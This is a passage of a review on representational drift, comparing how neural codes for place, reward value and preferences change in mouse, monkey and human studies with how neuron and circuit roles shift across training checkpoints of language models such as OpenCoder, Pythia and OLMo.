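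Researchers think granule cells help animals distinguish similar experiences, so GoodSmith and colleagues interpret drift as a way of giving repeated visits to the same place separate representations. Their finding that inhibiting the dentate gyrus reduces drift in CA1 fits that interpretation, but inhibition would have the same effect if the dentate gyrus simply passed changing signals to CA1. Van der Veldt and colleagues similarly suggest that, throughout the brain, each stage inherits the changes in its inputs and adds some of its own.

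### When new experience slows drift

If drift is a side effect of learning, learning something new should speed it up. The brain uses many of the same neurons for different memories, so changing connections to store a new memory should disturb old ones. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024), in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, tested this by recording place cells in mice that visited a familiar track over several weeks. After each visit, they put the mice in a new environment for an hour. To their surprise, the place cells' activity on the familiar track drifted less than it did without the extra experience.

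Van der Veldt and colleagues contrast this result with Pashakhanloo's work on irrelevant stimuli, which they take to suggest that learning additional tasks could speed up drift. The conflict is less direct than it sounds, because Pashakhanloo studied input that a network had already learned to ignore, mixed in with the input for its current task, whereas the mice explored somewhere new after leaving the track. The result is stronger evidence against the general idea that new learning overwrites old codes.

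Elyasaf and colleagues propose that each memory occupies its own region in the space of possible activity patterns. A memory can drift within that space, but regions that other memories occupy limit where it can go. On this view, a new environment slows drift on the track because the memory of that environment leaves less room.

*Hebbian learning accounts for the effects of experience and novel exposure* offers a different explanation, which keeps the overwriting model but adds two assumptions. The first is that the inputs to CA1 that are active on the track overlap very little with those active in the new environment, so learning about one barely disturbs the other. The second is that the total amount of learning over a given period is fixed, so the new environment takes a large share of it and leaves less to alter the code for the track.

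An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying how closely the new environment resembles the track. If the inputs overlapped heavily, the new experience could speed up drift under the overwriting model, but under Elyasaf and colleagues' proposal a neighbouring memory should still restrict it. Artificial networks ordinarily have no fixed limit on learning, since a developer can add training steps, so there is little reason to expect new training to stabilise their old codes in the same way.

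### Possible uses of drift

The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists three views of drift. It may be a fault that the brain has to compensate for, a means of continual learning, or a way of marking when things happened. Theorists have since developed another possibility, that drift leads the brain to more robust solutions.

The time-stamp hypothesis comes from Rubin and colleagues' 2015 study of mice on two tracks. The group of active hippocampal cells changes gradually, so events close together in time share more cells than events far apart, even if they happen in different places. This overlap could help an animal link events from the same day and distinguish today's visit to a place from last week's.

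An experimenter can use the same overlap to reconstruct the order of several days, by trying every possible order and picking the one in which neighbouring days have the most similar activity. In the excitability simulation, this worked only when drift was gradual. If the ensemble never changed, all days looked alike, and if it changed completely every day, no two days were more similar than any others. Even with gradual drift, similarity alone cannot show which end of the sequence came first, because reversing the order leaves the same days next to each other.

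Nobody has shown that an animal uses this information. Geva and colleagues found that firing rates changed with elapsed time while spatial tuning changed with experience, which complicates the idea of a single time-stamp. The hypothesis also fits the hippocampus, which records events, better than the visual cortex, where dating events has no obvious use.

The argument that drift improves robustness is based on simulations and mathematics. In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) modelled drift as a random walk among the sets of synaptic weights that produce the same behaviour. Many input levels leave a neuron silent and many others saturate it, driving it to its maximum rate, but only one input level produces any given rate in between. There are therefore more solutions with many silent or saturated neurons, at least when the model allows large weights, so a random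 walk tends to end up among them. These solutions are also robust, because a small change in input leaves a silent neuron silent and a saturated neuron saturated. Natrajan and Fitzgerald conclude that drift helps preserve memories and is not merely a by-product.

*The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* reports that drift in the mouse visual cortex closely resembles the drift that dropout causes in artificial networks. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them, which helps it handle new examples. The resemblance suggests that drift might have a similar benefit in brains, but it is not evidence that animals with more drift generalise better.

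Robustness also hinders learning, because a silent neuron does not respond to small changes in its weights. In Natrajan and Fitzgerald's model, drift makes new learning harder, and the brain needs a separate process to make neurons responsive again before it can learn something new. This counts against the idea that drift itself makes room for new memories. Van der Veldt and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from research on continual learning. They argue that a system that can keep learning while retaining what it knows will tend to drift as a result, but that the drift does not help it learn or remember.

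Drift is most likely a by-product in general, though the brain may exploit it in places. Noise and continued learning are enough to produce drift, and any robustness it might bring would not explain why it continues. In Ratzon and colleagues' simulations, robustness improved during the directed period, but the tuning of single units kept changing long after the network had stopped getting flatter. They note, however, that natural surroundings never stay constant, so a wild animal might never finish the directed period.

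The best case for drift having a function is in the hippocampus, and the dentate gyrus experiment offers a way to test it. If drift marks when events happened, mice with inhibited granule cells should find it harder to judge which of two visits to the same place was more recent. The test would need a control task of similar difficulty that doesn't depend on time, because inhibiting these cells could impair memory for other reasons.

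## Do the neurons that carry preferences drift?

In the mouse prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps guide choices, neurons that carry preferences seem to drift less than place cells do. But the evidence is thin. Most recordings cover only days or weeks, and they measure things like how much reward a smell predicts or how much a mouse prefers one juice to another, which are narrower than a lasting value.

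### Neurons that respond to the worth of a smell

In these experiments, the value of a cue is the reward an animal has learned to expect from it. In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023) taught thirsty mice that some odours were always followed by a reward, others half the time, and the rest never. The mice licked in anticipation, and did so more when the reward was more likely.

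The team used two odours of each kind to separate value from smell. A neuron that encodes value should respond most to both odours that guarantee a reward, less to both uncertain ones, and least to the two that predict no reward. For each neuron, the researchers compared this pattern with 152 alternatives and used a statistical model to separate responses to the odours from activity linked to licking. In electrode recordings from 11 brain regions, the value pattern was the best fit for 14 per cent of the neurons that responded to odours, more than any other pattern. Similar patterns were the best fit for another 35 per cent. Value cells appeared in every region and were slightly more common in the prefrontal cortex.

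The team tested stability by imaging the prelimbic area, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, in eight other mice and following 371 neurons through three training sessions. Individual neurons kept their roles. Neurons that responded mainly to the odours in the third session had also done so in the first two, and the same was true of neurons linked to licking. In five of the mice, these roles largely carried over to a second set of odours on separate days.

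However, the main tests checked only whether each neuron's responses stayed more similar over time than expected by chance. Place cells in CA1 would pass a similar test despite their heavy turnover. The mice were also still learning at the start. The number of neurons that responded to the odours more than doubled during the first session, so a comparison of the first and third sessions mixes drift with learning.

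### Why a few days are not enough

Recordings from the piriform cortex suggest that neural responses can look stable over a week and still drift over a longer period. In *Transient and Persistent Representations of Odor Value in Prefrontal Cortex*, Wang, Boboila and colleagues (2020) followed piriform neurons through four training sessions over a week. A decoder trained on the first day's activity could still identify which of four odours a mouse was smelling 74 per cent of the time on the last day, compared with about 26 per cent by chance. The team describes the responses as largely unchanged. In the 32-day electrode recordings from the same area, however, the responding cells changed. A prefrontal code that looks steady for a few days could likewise drift over months.

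*Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* reports on 87 neurons followed through only three sessions as mice learned to respond to some odours and hold back for others. Neurons that send signals to the medial prefrontal cortex encoded an odour's value, good or bad, more stably than neurons that send signals back to the olfactory bulb. If longer recordings confirm this, the prefrontal cortex may receive a steadier signal about value than recordings from a random sample of olfactory neurons would suggest.

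Some recordings of the medial prefrontal cortex span several weeks, but they concern choices rather than value. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* describes experiments in which mice used a scent of vanilla or coconut to decide which arm of a maze to visit for a reward. Imaging showed that the same deep-layer neurons encoded the choice stably for weeks.

### Forty weeks of choosing juice

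The longest of these recordings come from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps animals compare options. *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable* (2024) reports on individual neurons imaged there for up to 40 weeks, a large part of a laboratory mouse's life, while the mice chose between two juices.

Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, explain how a task of this kind measures preferences. Two odours reach the mouse at once, one from the left and one from the right. Each odour's identity indicates which juice is on offer, and its strength indicates how many drops. The mouse chooses by licking one of two spouts. Leaving aside any bias towards one side, the probability that it picks the less-liked juice B is

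P(B) = 1 / (1 + (ρ · q_A / q_B)^η),

where q_A and q_B are the numbers of drops on offer, ρ is the exchange rate between the juices and η measures how consistently the mouse chooses. If ρ is 2, the mouse is indifferent between one drop of A and two drops of B. If η is 3, raising the offer to four drops of B makes the mouse choose B 89 per cent of the time.

With this exchange rate, researchers can put both juices on one scale of value. They can then test whether a neuron's activity changes with the value of one offer, with the value of the chosen offer, or only with the side the mouse chose.

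The 40-week study compared each neuron's activity between pairs of sessions in two ways. It checked whether the neuron still encoded the same variable, and it calculated the cosine similarity of the two activity profiles,

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b list the neuron's responses under the same conditions in the two sessions. A neuron that responds 1, 2 and 3 to small, medium and large offers, and later 2, 4 and 6, scores a perfect 1. If its responses reverse to 3, 2 and 1, it still scores 0.71, unless the researchers first subtract the average. The check on the encoded variable is therefore an important addition.

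The results showed high stability and modest drift. The researchers estimate that, at this rate, drift would not randomise the circuit within the animal's lifetime. The study provides evidence about single cells as well as the population, and it covers a much longer period than the other studies of value.

A high cosine similarity does not show that a readout with fixed weights would keep working, because it ignores changes in the overall strength of a neuron's response, which would alter a weighted sum. Assigning each neuron to one variable can also hide changes. Livi and colleagues reanalysed recordings from mice choosing between juices and found that about half of the neurons represented two or more variables. Such a neuron could keep the same main variable while the mixture changed.

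Stable value neurons also do not guarantee stable preferences, though they may help. Livi and colleagues calculated the value of each offer from the exchange rate, ρ, in that day's session. If a mouse came to like juice A more, so that ρ rose from 2 to 3, a neuron whose activity still rose with the value of A would keep its role even though the mouse's preference had changed.

### When the code moves to another area

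Wang and colleagues also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, where the results were quite different. Before learning, its neurons responded weakly and inconsistently to all four odours. After learning, 29 per cent responded strongly to each of the rewarded odours, and a decoder could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded odours 97 per cent of the time. With further training, these responses faded, while lasting responses to both kinds of odour emerged in the medial prefrontal cortex. Experiments that silenced each area with light suggested that learning depended first on the orbitofrontal cortex and then on the medial prefrontal cortex.

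The difference between the two tasks may explain why one orbitofrontal code lasted and the other did not. A mouse choosing between juices has to compare new offers on every trial, whereas a fixed link between an odour and water can become routine. The mice in the second experiment consolidated what they had learned while the areas carrying it changed, which counts against the fixed-carrier claim for a simple association. However, this is not a typical case of drift, because the change was part of learning.

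Evidence from the amygdala, a region important for learning about threats and rewards, is also hard to interpret. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* cites a finding that retraining a fear memory changes which amygdala neurons make up its engram, the group of cells that stores the memory. Because retraining is a new experience, the finding does not show whether the engram would have drifted without it.

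In the hippocampus, neurons that signal an expected reward do not seem especially stable. *Dynamic and stable hippocampal representations of social identity and reward expectation* reports on 811 neurons followed in three mice for four days. Each day, the experimenters reversed which trials led to a reward. Of the neurons that signalled a reward on days 2 and 3, 64.5 per cent had preferred rewarded trials on day 1, and 61.3 per cent did so on day 4. The researchers call this stable, but they had selected neurons whose preference was consistent across two days, so a typical neuron may well have been less stable.

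### Lasting object values in monkeys

Kim and Hikosaka (2013), who studied monkeys, point out in *Distinct basal ganglia circuits controlling behaviors guided by flexible and stable values* that an animal has to update an object's value after recent experience but also retain what it has learned from long experience. These demands conflict, and the brain appears to handle temporary and lasting values in different places.

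One such division lies within the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. According to *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail* (Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka, 2014), neurons in the caudate's head learn the values of objects quickly and flexibly, while neurons in its tail learn them slowly but retain them. *Basal ganglia circuits for reward value-guided behavior* (Hikosaka, Kim and colleagues, 2014) describes how signals from the head and tail travel through different parts of the substantia nigra to an area that controls eye movements, so the animal tends to look at high-value objects.

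*Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations* reports long-term value memory in the ventral striatum, just below the head of the caudate, in both monkeys and people. In the human experiment, participants spent five days learning which objects were good and which were bad. Brain scans then showed no difference in the caudate head's response to good and bad objects, consistent with that region mainly handling flexible values.

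These findings show which regions retain values, but not whether the same neurons keep doing so. A brain scan measures changes in blood oxygen across very many neurons at once, and the caudate tail could retain the value of every object even if its neurons regularly exchanged roles.

### More like the hippocampus or the motor cortex?

The following recordings tracked the same cells in mice, but they differ greatly in length and in what they measured.

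| Area | Source | Period | Result for single cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | Ottenheimer and colleagues | Three training sessions | Responses to odours and licking mostly kept their type |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable* | Up to 40 weeks | High stability, modest drift |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Wang and colleagues | Four to five days, then further training | Responses to rewarded odours appeared, then faded |
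| Medial prefrontal cortex | *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* | Weeks | Choice coding stayed stable |
| Hippocampus | *Dynamic and stable hippocampal representations of social identity and reward expectation* | Four days | About 60 per cent of selected reward cells kept their preference |

Value-coding neurons in the prefrontal cortex seem closer in stability to the neurons in the steadier motor cortex recordings than to place cells. The main evidence is the 40-week study, which covers one task in one species. Ottenheimer and colleagues note that other teams have seen prefrontal codes change over time, and the evidence on motor cortex is also mixed. The hippocampal result suggests that encoding reward does not by itself make a neuron stable, so its brain area may matter more. There is too little evidence on the amygdala and the monkey caudate to include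 them in the comparison.

### The worth of a cue and the values of a person

The learned worth of a cue depends on two things, which a simple formula can separate:

value of cue = probability of reward × worth of reward.

Ottenheimer and colleagues varied the first factor. Wang and colleagues swapped the rewarded and unrewarded odours in another experiment, and the mice began to lick for the odours they had previously ignored. The odours' values had reversed, but the mice still wanted water. Orbitofrontal responses also depended on whether the mice were thirsty. A neuron that tracks a cue's value should change in these cases, even if the animal's underlying preferences stay the same.

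The juice task comes closer to measuring a lasting preference because it measures the relative worth of two rewards. But a taste for one juice is far narrower than a value such as honesty or loyalty. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* defines human values as abstract ideals that people consider important in their lives. Researchers usually measure these values by asking people to rate or rank them.

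Researchers need to question the same people repeatedly to find out whether these values last. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* explains that a survey at a single date cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a particular period. If seventy-year-olds value tradition more than thirty-year-olds do, they may have changed with age, or they may have valued it just as much at thirty.

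The German research in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed people for 18 years, from their late twenties to their mid to late forties. According to the paper, scholars broadly assume that values stay rather stable after youth, but the earlier evidence is scarce and largely inconclusive. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which summarises long-term German data from 1999 to 2017 and from 1990 to 2016, reports that changes in people's priorities become less pronounced. Human values therefore seem only relatively stable. Researchers think events such as wars, economic crises, parenthood and retirement can still change them.

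Because these surveys did not record neurons and the animal recordings did not measure abstract ideals, together they cannot show whether someone who has valued honesty for twenty years still relies on the same neurons to do so. To find out, researchers would have to follow identified neurons in people for years and repeatedly assess those people's values.

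## Do artificial networks drift while their behaviour stays the same?

Researchers can look for drift in an artificial network by comparing checkpoints from its training. Studies that do this all find that networks keep reorganising internally after mastering a task, but disagree about how much.

The most direct search for drift is *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), which tracked how a language model handled 169 elements of the programming language Python. The neurons that responded most to each element were still changing after the model had trained on two trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Researchers who tracked other parts of other models have found more persistence.

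### Measuring drift in a code model

OpenCoder-1.5B is a language model for writing programs. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, it learned to predict the next token in a text. Like most language models, it is a transformer. Each layer consists mainly of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block, which then processes each position separately. Wilam treated each of the 147,456 hidden units in the MLP blocks as a neuron and compared 35 checkpoints, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens into training.

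Each of the 169 elements, or constructs, is a piece of Python's grammar or a built-in function, such as the loop keyword *for* or the function *len*. Wilam generated prompts in which the construct played its normal role, and others in which the same word appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. The score of neuron i for a construct is

sᵢ = (average zᵢ in the role) − (average zᵢ out of the role),

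where zᵢ is the neuron's activation relative to its average on ordinary code, in units of its usual spread. A neuron that averages 2.5 when *for* starts a loop and 0.5 when it sits in a comment scores 2. The 5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 of them, make up the construct's carrier set. The name is a little premature, since a neuron can respond strongly to loops without the model's output depending on it. Wilam tested for dependence separately.

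Different prompts would pick out a somewhat different carrier set even if the model had not changed. To measure this difference, Wilam generated the whole collection of prompts twice from the same design. At a trained checkpoint, the two versions, called twins, typically gave carrier sets that shared 84 per cent of their members, compared with 5 per cent for two random sets. The other 16 per cent is the noise unit, and only turnover beyond it counts as a change in the model. The twins use the same eight basic program structures per construct, so the noise unit covers variation in the surrounding code but not in the structures.

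### Behaviour settles and membership does not

Wilam measured behaviour at positions where Python's grammar largely decides the next token. For instance, a colon has to follow *for x in y*. Only 16 of the 169 constructs have such positions. The loss at a position is −ln p, in nats, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Where the grammar allowed only one token, the loss was about 0.09 nats, or a probability of about 91 per cent. Where it allowed a few, the loss was roughly the lowest achievable from knowing only how often each one occurs.

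The model reached this level by 84 billion tokens, 4 per cent of the way through the recorded training. Of the 24 series of losses that Wilam followed for the 16 constructs, 20 were flat from then until the end, four rose and none fell. Under the strictest definition of "flat", however, 14 rose, so the model's performance at these positions may have worsened slightly.

Wilam then removed each construct's current carriers from the network and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random neurons. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint (4.19 billion tokens), 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. These figures mean that removing the carriers, rather than random neurons, lowered the probability of the correct token by about 6 per cent at the first checkpoint and by about a third at the end.

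The model therefore came to rely more on whichever neurons were carriers at the time, though most of the evidence for this comes from early training. The 95 per cent intervals at 84 billion tokens (0.03 to 0.66) and at the end (0.10 to 0.70) overlap almost completely. At both points, for eight of the 16 constructs, removing the carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets of neurons.

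Meanwhile, the membership of the carrier sets never settled for any of the 169 constructs. Near the end of training, 30 per cent of a typical set still differed between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, in addition to the 16 per cent that differed because of noise.

By the end of training, only 14 per cent of the neurons in the sets from 84 billion tokens were still members. Removing an old set from the final model raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.42, so this is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This does not prove that the old carriers had become irrelevant, because for four of the 14 constructs that Wilam could test, removing them did more damage than removing any random set. But they clearly mattered less than the current carriers, whose removal raised the loss by a further 0.28 nats.

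The information remained easy to find. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, recognised a construct with a median accuracy of 99.8 to 99.9 per cent at each of three trained checkpoints. Like a decoder fitted to a mouse's neurons on a given day, this shows that the information is present, but not that one probe with fixed weights would work throughout training.

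### Could the carriers have settled unnoticed?

Before examining the record, Wilam predicted that most carrier sets would settle and fixed a rule for deciding when. The original rule found some settled sets, but twelve constructs all appeared to settle at the same checkpoint, 1.527 trillion tokens, which was suspicious.

The cause was the spacing of the checkpoints. The rule compared each checkpoint with a later one, and carrier sets look more alike when the two are closer together. Near the end of training, only nearby checkpoints were left to compare, so the sets seemed to have stabilised. No construct passed Wilam's revised rule, which counted a set as settled only if comparisons over different distances agreed and the set stayed stable at two or more further checkpoints.

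Changing a rule after seeing the data is a reason for caution, so it matters whether the new rule could have detected settling. Wilam added artificial settling to the measured series and applied the rule again. It detected about 99 per cent of abrupt settlings between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and nearly all gradual ones up to 500 billion, but none of the gradual ones that began at 1 trillion tokens or later. Some carrier sets could therefore have been gradually settling when the record ended.

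### A lasting pool of neurons

The change slowed over time. Early in the record, the carrier sets of checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by 54 per cent beyond the noise. By 84 billion tokens, this had fallen to 19 per cent. For checkpoints further apart, the difference kept falling until the end of training but did not reach the noise level.

Neurons that left a set often came back. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints and found that 57 per cent of the neurons later rejoined the same set, compared with 17 per cent of similar neurons that had been outside it at the same moment. Half of the absences lasted 10,000 steps or less. Most departures were too large to be explained by small fluctuations around the 5 per cent threshold. Lost place fields returned in a similar way in the 2013 mouse study.

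The carrier sets did not recur as a whole. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the carrier set at every checkpoint was most like the one at a neighbouring checkpoint, which rules out a model that switches among a few fixed arrangements. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, from which training keeps drawing a different sample.

The change also had some direction. OpenCoder treats an indented *for* and an unindented one as different tokens, although they do the same job. The overlap between their carrier sets rose from 44 per cent of the maximum that the noise would allow at the first checkpoint to 59 per cent at the end. All twelve constructs with two such tokens moved towards grouping them by role.

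Wilam based one prediction on Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's calculation that responses to common inputs drift more slowly. In OpenCoder, the carriers of common constructs were no steadier than those of rare ones. Over the first 84 billion tokens, the median correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of carriers it kept was −0.07, where the theory predicts a positive correlation. A pilot on 30 constructs had given +0.54, but this did not replicate in the larger sample.

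This is a reason not to apply the calculation directly to a large language model, but it doesn't affect the mathematics for small linear networks. Wilam also had to estimate frequencies from a public collection of Python files, because OpenCoder's developers had not released its training data.

The weights themselves offer a clue to the cause. If every training step moved a weight by about the learning rate η in an unrelated direction, D steps would move it by about

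η × √D.

With OpenCoder's learning rate of 0.0003, 25,000 steps would give about 0.047. In the one layer that Wilam examined, the weights moved about 65 per cent as far as this early in training and 30 per cent as far late in training. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, as though the weights were wandering within a shrinking region. (The percentages assume a common type of training algorithm, since the developers did not say which they used, but the fall between early and late training does not depend on this.)

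Wilam thinks it most likely that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that noise moves the network among them. The reason the region shrinks is unclear. The carriers of every construct changed more slowly in a side branch of training where the developers lowered the learning rate, but the training data changed at the same time. To separate the two effects, Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

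### How far the result reaches

This single-author paper covers one training run of one model, tested on artificial prompts. Nobody has yet repeated the work. It demonstrates drift for at most 16 constructs, because turnover counts as drift only if performance stays stable, and Wilam could measure performance for only those 16. For the other 153, some of the turnover may reflect continued learning.

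Even for the 16, the prompts test only whether the model can predict the token the grammar requires, which is a much smaller skill than using a loop well. The model's overall loss on its training text was also still falling. It was like a mouse that has mastered the maze but is still learning many other things every day.

### Grammar in Pythia: the same neurons by a different route

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models make a verb agree with its subject. After "The key to the cabinet", a model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", and after "The keys to the cabinet", it should do the opposite. They analysed models from the Pythia family, which has public checkpoints from throughout training, using one run of a model with about a billion weights and ten runs of a smaller one.

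Their aim was to find the circuit for the task, meaning the connected parts of the network that carry it out. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb as a gap,

G = ln(probability of right verb / probability of wrong verb),

and called a group of parts necessary to the extent that G shrank when they replaced the group's activity with its average:

necessity = (G − G after replacement) / G.

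In the larger model at the end of training, G was 3.48. Replacing the activity of one small circuit reduced it to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent. A second measure, sufficiency, is how far the verb preference moves towards "are" when the circuit's activity from the plural sentence is inserted into the singular one.

All the models learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000. The larger model was 99 per cent accurate at that point and 95 per cent at the end. Over the same period, different attention heads took over carrying the subject's number to the verb. In the larger model, two heads in one layer carried nearly all of this information early on, but by step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. The set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end in all 11 runs.

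The neurons were steadier. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons, active at the subject, that was at least 50 per cent necessary and 50 per cent sufficient. In the larger model, this group had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the final group. In the smaller model, the neurons that were in the group at every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up a median of 85 per cent of the smallest group in the run. Many neurons therefore kept their role in the task but came to influence the verb through a different head.

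Sudden spikes in the loss could disturb this pattern. In two runs of the smaller model, the number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply again when the loss spiked.

### Stable parts with unstable effects

Whole components can settle even earlier. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) examined how models track the roles things play in an event. A good continuation of "The courier delivered the package to the" is a place, such as "office", but if "with" replaces "to", a good continuation is an instrument, such as "truck". The circuits they traced consist of attention heads and entire MLP blocks.

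Aljaafari and colleagues counted a circuit's parts as settled once the sets of parts at neighbouring checkpoints had a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.6 twice in a row. The Jaccard overlap is the number of members two sets share divided by the number of distinct members across both, so two sets of 20 with 15 members in common score 15/25, or 0.6. In the January 2026 version of the preprint, the parts for instruments and locations settled by step 128, those for times by step 5,000, and those for beneficiaries only by step 50,000. The connections between the parts kept changing in strength, and the researchers describe the whole process as gradual refinement without sudden transitions.

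A circuit's ability to do the task by itself changed much less steadily. For beneficiaries, it spiked around step 50,000, dropped sharply and then partly recovered. So even when a circuit's parts stay the same, they may not keep contributing in the same way.

The criterion also allows slow drift, because it compares only neighbouring checkpoints. If a quarter of a 20-part circuit were replaced at each checkpoint, always with parts that had not been in it before, each comparison would score 0.6, but after five comparisons fewer than a quarter of the original parts would remain.

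An earlier study of Pythia, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), found that particular types of attention head appear at about the time the model learns the tasks that depend on them. According to Yao and colleagues, that study also found that a circuit can keep carrying out the same procedure while its components and size change.

### Facts in two kinds of network

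The design of a network may affect how much its neurons change. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all its weights for every token, with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to eight of them.

The team tested both on 906 simple associations, such as the capital of a country. They scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the right answer,

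I(v) = log p(answer with v's output) − log p(answer without it),

and tracked the top 1 per cent. In the dense model, the Jaccard overlap between successive checkpoints peaked at 10.2 per cent early in training and fell to 4.9 per cent by the end. Since the sets are equal in size, this means that a checkpoint kept about 19 per cent of the previous one's top neurons at the peak and only 9 per cent at the end. In the mixture-of-experts model, the final overlap was 44.2 per cent, or about 61 per cent of the neurons kept.

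Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of experts, but the two models also differed in training data, number of layers and length of training. They also did not measure how much the rankings would vary with different prompts, which Wilam did with the twins. Some of the turnover in the dense model could therefore be noise. Some could also be learning, because the comparison was not limited to facts that the model already knew.

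### Neurons and features that persist

Some neurons have close counterparts in separately trained copies of a model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models trained from different random starting points. It counted a neuron as universal if its activity matched that of a neuron in another copy much more closely than it matched any in a randomly mixed version of that copy. About 5 per cent of neurons qualified. More than 80 per cent of these were still universal 100,000 training steps later, and in the last layers more than 90 per cent were.

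This is good evidence of a stable minority of neurons, but the test counts a neuron as persistent if it matches some neuron in another copy at both times, and the match could in principle be a different neuron each time. Nandan and colleagues also examined only three checkpoints, the first a quarter of the way through training.

Researchers can also leave individual neurons aside and track features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did so with a crosscoder. This is an additional network that learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints together. It combines the activations x_c from every checkpoint c into a single list of feature strengths f, and from f it reconstructs each checkpoint's activations:

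x̂_c = W_c f + b_c.

To find out when a feature mattered, the team estimated how much removing it would hurt the model's grammar at each checkpoint, then expressed each estimate as a share of the feature's total across checkpoints. In a Pythia model, a feature that detected the noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A feature that detected prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so nearly all of its effect was at the last checkpoint.

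The model's grammar scores barely changed between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Most of the important features were common to both checkpoints, but many others mattered at only one. During training, detectors of particular word fragments gave way to detectors of broader grammatical categories. Bayazit and colleagues sorted the features into these types using their own labels, which they admit are partly subjective.

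### Neurons, heads, circuits or features?

| What researchers tracked | Source | Model | Result after early training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% of neurons that respond most | Wilam | OpenCoder-1.5B | Never settled |
| The 1% of neurons that matter most for facts | Wang and colleagues | OLMo-7B (dense) | High turnover throughout |
| The same | Wang and colleagues | OLMoE-1B-7B (experts) | Increasingly stable |
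| Small groups of neurons needed for agreement | Yao and colleagues | Pythia | Mostly persisted |
| Heads that carry agreement | Yao and colleagues | Pythia | Leading heads changed |
| Heads and MLP blocks for roles in an event | Aljaafari and colleagues | Pythia | Parts settled, connections did not |
| Neurons shared by separate copies | Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Over 80% persisted |
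| Learned features | Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo, BLOOM | Many persisted, new ones arose |

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the units studied. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it can remain part of a circuit even if the neurons contributing to that circuit change completely. But larger units are not always more stable, since in Pythia the attention heads changed more than the neurons.

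Features can persist for a different reason. The crosscoder has a separate table of weights W_c for each checkpoint, so a single crosscoder feature may correspond to different neurons, and even different directions, at different times. This is roughly what alignment did for the monkeys' motor cortex, and the crosscoder's results are consistent with turnover among the underlying neurons.

The results of Wilam and of Yao and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile, because both tracked neurons after performance had levelled off. Wilam chose neurons by their response, whereas Yao and colleagues chose them by their effect on the output. This difference in selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because Wang and colleagues also chose neurons by their effect and found high turnover in the dense model.

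The size of the groups may matter more. Yao and colleagues followed a few dozen neurons, and the other two teams followed thousands. A task could depend on a few stable neurons, with a large and changing group of others contributing. Wilam's data give little support for this, since narrower carrier sets changed about as fast as wider ones, but even the narrowest had 744 neurons. Applying both methods to the same checkpoints would be a fair test, and it looks feasible because Wilam has already checked that most of the Python prompts work on a Pythia model.

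### How this differs from drift in brains

An artificial network can keep its behaviour steady much more easily than a brain can. Training normally uses backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the network's output. When a neuron's response changes, the same procedure can adjust the weights that read from it. Neuroscientists know of no brain signal with this reach and precision, so their models rely on local repairs such as self-healing readouts. OpenCoder's steady performance is therefore weak evidence about how a mouse keeps turning the right way.

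The parts of an artificial network are also permanent, unlike synapses. Ordinary training doesn't add or remove units, and it changes only the strength of their connections. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that developers can imitate biological turnover by resetting weights towards their random starting values, which some do to keep a network able to learn. OpenCoder's carriers changed without any units being lost or replaced, so drift does not require turnover, though turnover may well contribute to drift in brains.

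Experimenters can also give a network exactly the same input at every checkpoint, so changes in gaze or arousal can't be mistaken for drift, as they could be in an animal. The only remaining question is whether the chosen prompts are representative.

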